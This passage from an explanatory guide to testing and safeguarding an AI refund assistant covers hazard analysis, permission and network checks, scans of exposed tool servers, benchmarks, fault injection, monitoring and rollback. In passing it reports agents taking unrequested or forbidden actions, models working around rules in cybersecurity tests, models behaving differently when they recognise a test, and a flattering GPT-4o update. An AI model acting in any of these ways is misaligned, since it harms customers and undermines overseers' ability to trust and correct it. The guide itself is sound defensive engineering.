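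### Starting from an attacker

*Threat modelling*, the more common method in security, starts from what an attacker could do. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a version for AI systems, analysts map how data flows through the system and mark the boundaries where the level of trust changes. They then list the threats at each boundary, diagram the steps an attack would need and choose defences by risk score.

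A threat model of the shop might include the card dispute, because a fraudster could claim the money twice. It would probably leave out the valid claim that goes unpaid and the recall batch that stops early, because no attacker gains from either. But many repairs help against both attacks and accidents. If PocketOS had asked what a thief could do with the token in its files, it might have replaced the token before the agent found it.

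Analysts can cover attackers in STPA by also asking whether an adversary could bring about each cause. Unlike a good threat model, though, this doesn't supply a list of current attack techniques. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend STPA, its security extension STPA-Sec, and threat modelling with up-to-date lists of threats. STPA seems the better place to start for the refund assistant, since most of the assistant's likely failures don't require an attacker.

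### STPA applied to language-model systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In the example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as intended.

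The analysis led to two rules that software outside the model can enforce. An email must not contain data that its recipient shouldn't see, and the agent must follow every change to an event with one email to each attendee. Doshi and colleagues then used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length in a simplified model of the agent. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were applied, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. However, the guarantee depends on correct labels for private data, which tool servers don't reliably provide.

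Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One hazard was that the assistant might recommend trails in dangerous conditions. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They also found that their own monitoring plan did not require anyone to check the dashboard regularly.

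Some of the 50 hazards, such as poor personalisation, hardly concern safety, and Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three. The handbook advises grouping hazards when there are more than about ten. Even a short list can create a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with 5 components and 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that cause them. The shop could start with the commands that move money or reveal personal data.

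A model can draft much of this analysis, but the drafting tool may have its own faults. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools for safety analysis and identified hazards including unlogged model calls, rules that change between runs and reports released with unresolved errors.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe control action they identified was ordering the agent to stop too late, because of a slow decision procedure or a delayed warning. They also found that introducing a new model can suddenly make monitoring unsuitable, because the company tuned the monitoring to the old model. Shire and Kim measured a fault of this kind in their filters. The public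 documents also assigned authority to widen a deployment but not to narrow it.

Tests of the model alone would not find these faults, which is a good argument for the method. The evidence that the method prevents accidents is much weaker. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model, Hong and colleagues worked through an example, and Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company's operations. None of these studies compared accidents in a deployed agent before and after an analysis.

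### Checking the built system

An analysis describes the system as people understand it, and the system they built may differ. Microsoft recommends an inventory of every model, tool, plug-in and data source that an agent uses. With that list, the shop can automate most of these checks:

| Check | Method | Fault it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | Compare what each credential allows with what the assistant used and what its job requires | The payment key can also change the shop's bank details |
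| Credentials within reach | Search files, settings and command history from the assistant's own account | A developer's key is in an old script |
| Calls that avoid the guardrail | Match every payment to a guardrail decision | The support inbox uses an older refund function |
| Open network | Try to connect to an outside server from the assistant's machine | Nobody attached the firewall rule to this machine |
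| Conflicting texts | Compare limits, dates and tool names in the prompt, tool descriptions and rules | The prompt counts 30 days from purchase, and the tool description counts from delivery |

A usage log alone doesn't reliably show which permissions an agent needs. The permission for recall refunds may go unused for a year and still be needed. The log can also make excess access look necessary, because many agents chose unnecessarily powerful tools in the tests cited by *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. The shop therefore needs a separate list of what the job requires.

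*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that an agent's add-on skills declare the permissions they need, as phone apps do, but finds that this fine-grained control is still uncommon. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses the text of each task to determine the permissions needed before the agent starts. The system withholds all other credentials, so the agent can't misuse them regardless of its reasoning.

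Anyone searching for credentials should also check what each one can do, because its name may be misleading. PocketOS, for example, had created its token for web domains. The shop can test the search by leaving a harmless fake key in a file.

Matching payments to guardrail decisions finds only routes that somebody has already used. Before release, the shop should send a forbidden refund through every route it knows and confirm that the payment service rejects any request without a guardrail decision.

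The network test has to run inside the assistant's environment, because a settings page may describe a restriction that isn't in force. The Claude evaluations ran with an open network, which nobody had checked. The tester should try both a domain name and an IP address, since a block on one may not cover the other. The same test should also confirm that a permitted connection succeeds. If every connection fails, the test program may be broken, and the result doesn't show that the network is blocked.

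A program can compare numbers and tool names, but conflicts in ordinary prose are harder to detect. A model can read all the texts together and list possible contradictions for the prompt's owner to check. False alarms do little harm here, because the list is short and the check doesn't hold up other work.

### Scans of live tool servers

Researchers have run some of these checks on other people's systems. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*). They contacted 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication, so anyone who could connect could use their tools. Another 2,312 relied on a fixed key or token, and 2,428 used OAuth.

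Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, which exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The 40.55% therefore measures how common the unsafe setting is, and is of little use for estimating how many servers could cause serious harm.

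Servers that required a login also had flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers tested only servers they could register with and test safely, so the 119 may not represent the rest.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers in July and actively tested 414 of them. He found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including ways to read databases and files. Across the 640 servers, 687 tools could run system commands without access controls. An agent's operator may not know that strangers can also use such a tool.

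Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. This is much higher than 40.55% partly because it includes servers that use a fixed key. On the same measure, the figure from Zhou and colleagues would be about 70%. The remaining gap may come from how each study found its servers.

These populations also change quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. He attributes this to rapid deployment without security review, though many may have been short experiments. Neither scan covers servers inside company networks or on users' own computers, so the percentages don't apply to business agents in general.

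Padilla points out that larger studies, including one of 67,057 registry entries, never contacted a live server. Such studies can find faults in published code or descriptions, but they can't detect that an operator has switched off a login requirement. The shop should therefore test its own tools from an outside machine, without credentials, and confirm that every call fails.

### Hazards that nobody thinks of

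*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that a real system can often behave in more ways than its analysts assume. One example is a program that selected patients for extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they used the cost of past care as a measure of medical need. Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were.

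Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably find different hazards in the same documents. The shop can use these differences to estimate how much it has missed. Suppose a refund clerk lists 12 unsafe situations, an engineer independently lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The engineer found half of the clerk's 12, so if the engineer also found half of all the situations, there are about 20. Together, the lists contain 16, which leaves about 4 that neither person thought of. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same things.

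Finding a hazard isn't enough if nobody acts on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the dangers before many well-known disasters, but organisational, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Each requirement from an analysis therefore needs an owner and a deadline. Without them, the shop may record the card dispute problem in a spreadsheet and leave it unfixed until it has paid somebody twice.

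Even a correct configuration leaves many decisions to the model. The refund assistant could pass every check in this section and still reject a valid claim or accept a false one. The shop can find out how often that happens only by running the assistant on test cases.

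## Behavioural tests before and after release

A behavioural test gives the refund assistant a request and checks what it does. The shop should test the assembled system, with the same prompt, tools, harness, guardrails and settings as in production. A test of the model alone can't reveal that somebody left the guardrail's limit at $1,000. The shop needs to simulate only the outside world. A second model plays the customer, and a copy of the payment service records refunds without moving money.

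### Turning rules into cases

The shop's rule allows refunds of up to $100 per order, counting earlier refunds and store credit, within 30 days of purchase. Testing this rule requires at least four kinds of test case.

| Kind of case | Request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | $80 for a leaking kettle on day 12 | One refund of $80 and a reply that confirms it |
| Forbidden | $60 on day 31 | No payment, and an offer to pass the case to a person |
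| Borderline | $60 on day 30, after $40 of store credit on the same order | One refund of $60, since the total is exactly $100 |
| Impossible within the rules | $80 on day 12, while the order database is down | No payment, and the case goes to a person |

The borderline case should have a matching case that asks for $61, which should go to the manager's queue. Such pairs expose mistakes in adding up totals or counting days. The impossible case tests whether the assistant gives up properly or looks for a way around the rules, as some Claude models did in the cybersecurity tests. An STPA can supply cases that the policy doesn't mention, such as a refund for a disputed purchase.

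Test cases can be wrong too. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) built 555 simulated business tasks, such as retail orders and customer support, and confirmed that a reference solution to each one reaches the required result. Tasks meant to be impossible need the opposite check. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes coding tasks impossible by altering their tests, then runs the original solution and an empty one against each altered test. If either passes, the task is still possible and is removed. On one set of tasks, this check removed 8.8% of one kind of alteration and 3.4% of another.

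### Checking the outcome as well as the reply

In one of Banerjee and colleagues' runs, an agent completed a $15.50 checkout twice. The reply, the tool calls and their order all passed their checks. The mistake was visible only in the customer's record, which showed 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across 16 systems, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the test as a whole.

The shop should therefore read the payment records after every test. It also has to check the reply, because the assistant can handle the money correctly and still make a false promise. A program should do as much of this checking as possible, and a model should judge only what a program can't, such as whether the reply explains a refusal.

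Tests should count forbidden attempts separately from completed actions. Banerjee and colleagues fail an agent for making a forbidden call even if the tool rejects it. If the model requests $900 for a kettle and the guardrail blocks the call, the shop loses nothing but learns that only the guardrail prevented the loss.

### τ-bench and other benchmarks

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A model plays a customer with a goal, and the agent has a written policy and tools for an airline or a shop. The grade depends on the final state of the database. τ²-bench, which Sierra announced in June 2025, added telecom support, where the customer has to carry out some steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) sorts its tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must make a correct change. τ³-bench followed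 in March 2026 and, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, adds banking and voice calls and corrects errors in the older tasks.

Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the older tasks, but the banking tasks are much harder. The agent has to find the rules in 698 documents, and some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. When *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced these tasks, the best model passed about 25.5% of them. Giving the agent exactly the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so finding the rules was just part of the difficulty. By early December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' independent leaderboard, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with 51.3%.

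Sierra's *τ-knowledge* also reports that many models carry out the expected actions and then add others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. A test that checks only for the required refund would miss an unrequested $20 voucher.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) tests agents in web applications and counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it and follows the organisation's policies. Three agents from 2024 completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% within policy. With five or more policies in force, the share completed within policy fell to 7.1%.

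More recent figures come from AutomationBench, which tests agents on office work across 40 simulated applications, such as Gmail and Salesforce. Agents use these through programming interfaces instead of a browser. The main score measures the share of objectives that an agent completes without breaking a business rule. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported a best score of 48.6%, and every model broke rules. The best score has since risen to 79.3%, for Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. The same model completes about 94% of objectives if broken rules don't count, so rule-breaking lowers its score by about 15 percentage points.

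A low number of violations means little by itself. On AutomationBench, small models such as Gemma 3 12B have the fewest violations, probably because they get little done. On Banerjee and colleagues' 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but passed the whole test in only 66.8%. An assistant that refuses every refund would pass all of the shop's tests for forbidden refunds, so the tests for allowed refunds have to count equally.

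These benchmarks can help the shop choose a model. They can't replace its own tests, because its policy, prompt and tools are different.

### Repeated success

An assistant that handles a case correctly in 90% of runs will get it right eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Each customer may ask only once, but similar requests arrive every day. Testing each case once would usually miss the problem, since the assistant has a 90% chance of passing.

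The power formula applies to one case at a time. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average success rate of 85.5% over three rounds. If every task had that rate, the model would have passed about 63% of them in all three rounds. It passed 78.2%, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. On Sierra's banking tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on all four, compared with the 2% that the same assumption would predict for all four. The shop should therefore run each case several times and look at the results case by case. A case that fails every time may well have a fixed cause, such as a missing rule, which is easier to find than the cause of a failure that occurs in one run out of ten.

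Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This is the wrong measure for a system that issues refunds, because a correct second attempt doesn't recover a wrong payment. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which systems differed by 7 points in tasks solved at least once in five runs, but by 44 points in tasks solved in all five.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. Across these models, which dated from early 2024 to mid-2026, consistency improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. However, the consistency measure gives the same score to an agent that always fails a task as to one that always succeeds, so repeated success is a more useful measure for the shop.

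### Swapping one component

The shop can learn what a new prompt does by running the same cases with the old and new prompts and keeping everything else fixed. It can test changes to tools, guardrails and models the same way. This is the attribution test from the Claude investigation, run before anything has gone wrong.

Testing every combination of two components can show whether one depends on the other. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests four models with data-handling rules in the prompt, with enforcement at the tools, with both and with neither. A similar test of the refund limit would show how much protection remains if somebody deletes the limit from the prompt.

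*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used the method to test three safeguards on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. The first had a model check each database change before the agent made it. The second let the agent correct a rejected change, and the third ended the conversation if the correction failed. Without safeguards, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations. Adding the safeguards one by one did not significantly reduce this rate.

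In the conversations that Im traced, the summary sent to the checking model left out the order's status and the customer's login, so the checker rejected valid requests. The agents used GPT-4.1 models, which are old, but a better model would have received the same incomplete summary. This is a good reason to test safeguards inside the finished system.

The way a system divides work is another component. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) keeps a bank's policy the same, changes how many agents share the job, and finds that splitting the work lowers compliance. In one arrangement, the coordinating agent sees only a written report from each helper, not the records behind it.

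### Injecting faults

In *fault injection*, testers make a component fail on purpose. For the refund assistant, they could let a payment go through but return a timeout, supply last week's order record, or remove the currency from a reply. The assistant passes if it pays at most once and doesn't confirm a refund it can't verify.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a way to do this repeatably:

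1. Run the agent with working tools and record every response.
2. Run it again with the recorded responses, but change one of them.
3. Apply a possible fix and repeat the run with exactly the same fault.

In one test of five agents on 120 scenarios, each agent passed between 77 and 105. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with visible faults, such as timeouts and refused permissions, but just under half of those in which the tool returned plausible but bad data. For example, when the agents had to find India's current population, the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents reported it as current, although the tool's response included the year.

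The third step showed which fixes worked. On the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. The pass rate for stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every fix, because repeating a lookup returns the same old record. The shop would do better to change the order service to reject records older than a few minutes.

Studies disagree about how well agents cope with faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) found that faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and that a model with 120 billion parameters was no more tolerant of them than one with 20 billion. Most of the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well. The results probably differ because Iannillo and Owotogbe injected mostly permanent faults, which no retry can overcome. They also tested only two models,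 both from the same family. When a fault is permanent, whether the assistant stops safely should matter more to the shop than whether it finishes the task.

### Changing wording that should not matter

Testers can reword a request and check that the outcome stays the same. A customer who writes "the kettle leaks, I want my money back" should get the same refund as one who writes "please refund my kettle, water is coming out of the bottom". Testers can also change the date format, reorder the details or rename the fields that a tool returns. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses such changes at two strengths, and the stronger set adds irrelevant details.

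Rabanser and colleagues gave each model five rewordings of every task. The models varied widely in their sensitivity to rewording, even though most handled technical faults and altered tool interfaces well. The newest models were generally only a little better than older ones.

A person has to confirm that the meaning stayed the same, because "I bought it 30 days ago" and "I bought it last month" could lead to different decisions under the shop's policy. The shop should also compare pass rates over several runs of each version.

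### Removing a guardrail on purpose

The shop can check its tests by raising the refund limit to $1,000 in staging and running all the cases. If everything still passes, the tests would not detect the same mistake in production. Programmers call this technique *mutation testing*.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 small changes to ten workflows and ran the agents 29,601 times. In one workflow, an agent answers airline passengers' questions but must not change their seats. Some changes removed restrictions like this one, and others connected an agent to a tool it was not allowed to use. In 177 cases, an agent then made a forbidden call in at least one of the available tests. Smaller test suites caught only some of these cases.

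| Test suite | Share of the 177 changes caught |
|---|---|
| A random tenth of the available tests | 40% |
| One or two tests for each agent | 50% |
| Quick tests of the agents nearest the start of the workflow | 56% |
| All tests, including one for every forbidden pairing of agent and tool | 100% |

The full suite's 100% follows from the design, because only changes it could detect were counted. The smaller suites were stand-ins for common practice, not real companies' tests. The gap still makes sense, since ordinary tests consist of permitted requests, which give the agent little reason to try anything else.

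A well-behaved model can also hide a missing guardrail, which is another reason to test the payment service directly, without the model.

### What 300 clean runs show

If the assistant breaks a rule in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 independent runs is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). So if 300 runs are clean, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

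| Clean independent runs | 95% upper limit | Violations a day at that limit, with 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the limit, but 300 clean runs don't rule out 100 violations a day. A single violation in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Repeating a case gives less information than adding a new one. If the shop runs 30 cases ten times each and every case either always passes or always fails, it has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit is about 10%. Im's 2,160 conversations were 24 runs of each of 90 tasks, so the analysis treated the tasks as the independent units.

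Running more tests is now cheap. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost Banerjee and colleagues about 3 cents a task, so 30,000 similar runs would cost about $900, plus the cost of the simulated customers and the judge. Writing thousands of distinct cases is harder. The shop should use a limit in code to prevent any violation that it can't accept even once a day. A few direct tests can then confirm that the limit works.

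### Why real conversations may go differently

The calculation assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real conversations and that the grading is correct. More runs don't help if either assumption is false.

Simulated customers are one source of error. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), changing only the model that played the customer moved one agent's score on τ²-bench's retail tasks from 57.0% to 80.7%. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared six simulators with 351 real sessions. The best scored 70 out of 100 for realism, and τ²-bench's scored 59. Unrealistic behaviour included offering too much technical help and accepting answers too easily. A simulated customer who gives up after one polite refusal is a poor test of whether an agent will keep enforcing the shop's 30-day rule.

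Test conditions also affect results. In Sierra's voice tests, agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, but only 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. The shop can make its test cases more realistic by basing them on old messages with the personal details removed, and by having staff play some of the customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks to measure how simulated customers differ from real ones.

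A test's expected answers may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. The models' accuracy was much higher on the other 26.

Automated judges can be consistently wrong. Im had a model based on GPT-4.1 mini read each conversation and decide whether the agent had handled it correctly. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with τ²-bench's database check on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations, two human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protected. The judge passed all 11, and still passed 10 when it could read the full transcripts.

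The strongest judge that Im tried passed 6 of the 11 faulty conversations. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple program did better. It caught all 11 by comparing only whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened.

That result overstates the program's performance, because those 11 cases were defined partly by an unexpected change. A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which the reviewers thought the agent had wrongly made or withheld a change. The program caught 24 of them, the database check caught 40, and the GPT-4.1 mini judges caught between 6 and 9. The program can't detect a refund of the wrong amount, so the shop should compare the full payment record with the expected one.

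People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed policy. Im and a colleague reviewed the same conversations and at first reached the same verdict on only 65% of them, rising to 74% after they discussed the criteria. Before the shop relies on a judge, it can plant a violation in some correct transcripts and count how many the judge finds. Bi and colleagues injected faults into successful runs to build a set of failures with known causes.

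A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Results can look too good if the model is more careful when it suspects an evaluation, or too bad if it believes that nothing it does is real. The latter may have happened when Anthropic recreated its cybersecurity incidents. The shop can avoid obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User, and search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because it can do so without mentioning it. Comparing how the assistant behaves in tests and on real requests is more informative.

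### Shadow runs and staged release

In a *shadow run*, the new version receives copies of real requests while the old version keeps serving customers. The harness lets the new version look up orders, but records the refunds it requests without issuing them. Each day, staff can review the cases where the two versions disagree.

Shadow runs solve the problem of unrealistic requests, but they work best for the first decision in a conversation. If the new version asks for a photo of the kettle and the old one doesn't, the customer's next message answers the old version. From then on, the new version is responding to a conversation that contains the old version's replies instead of its own.

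A staged release gives the new version to a small share of customers, then increases that share in steps. If 1% of 10,000 daily conversations go to the new version, it handles 100 a day. With a violation rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one violation is 39% in one day and 99% in ten days. The first stage should therefore last long enough for violations to be likely to appear and for complaints to arrive, because a customer may not notice a missing refund for weeks. During that stage, the shop can lower the autonomy setting to $20 to limit the damage.

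Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot. Setting them in advance matters because a disappointing result is tempting to accept once the launch date is near.

### Logs and rollback

When something goes wrong, the shop needs to know exactly which system acted. For each refund, the log should record the versions of the model, the prompt, the tool descriptions and the guardrail rules, along with the settings in force, the guardrail's decision and any approval. Without these records, investigators can't replay the run with one part changed.

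The log has to record which model actually responded. In the AutomationBench tests in July, which used ordinary business tasks, a new Anthropic classifier caused Claude Fable 5 to fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 18% of tasks. An operator that had tested only Fable 5 would have had an untested model handling those tasks.

The shop should decide before the release what will trigger a *rollback*, the return to the previous version. A single refund above $100 without an approval record should be enough, because the code is supposed to make that impossible. More common events need a threshold. Suppose the guardrail normally blocks 2 refund requests per 1,000 conversations, and the shop rolls back if it blocks 6 or more in a batch of 1,000. Even at the normal rate, about 1.7% of batches would trigger a rollback by chance. If the true rate tripled, the shop would roll back after the first batch about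 55% of the time and within two batches about 80% of the time. A lower threshold would detect a real increase sooner but cause more needless rollbacks.

A rollback has to restore the prompt, tools, rules and model together, since a new prompt may not suit the old model. It doesn't recover money already paid out, and it may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model. The shop therefore needs a fallback that works with any version, such as sending every refund to the manager, and should practise using it.

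### Testing again after every change

Small updates can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers don't intend. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery. The trial with users could not replace such a test, because people tend to like being flattered.

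Changes outside the model can have the same effect, as with the code update that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts. A model update can also disrupt an unchanged filter.

A better model can also need new tests. Sierra found Claude Opus 4.7 less prone than Opus 4.6 to take actions customers had not requested. If a shop had added firm warnings to its prompt to restrain the older model, those warnings might make the newer one refuse valid refunds.

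The shop should therefore rerun its tests after every change to the model, prompt, tools, rules or settings, and at regular intervals in case a provider changes something without notice. It can run a short set of cases on every edit and the full set before each release. It should also set aside some cases that nobody uses while adjusting the prompt, because developers can otherwise tune the assistant to pass the tests they know. Each out-of-policy refund found in production should become a new case, with several variations so that the fix works for more than one customer's exact wording.
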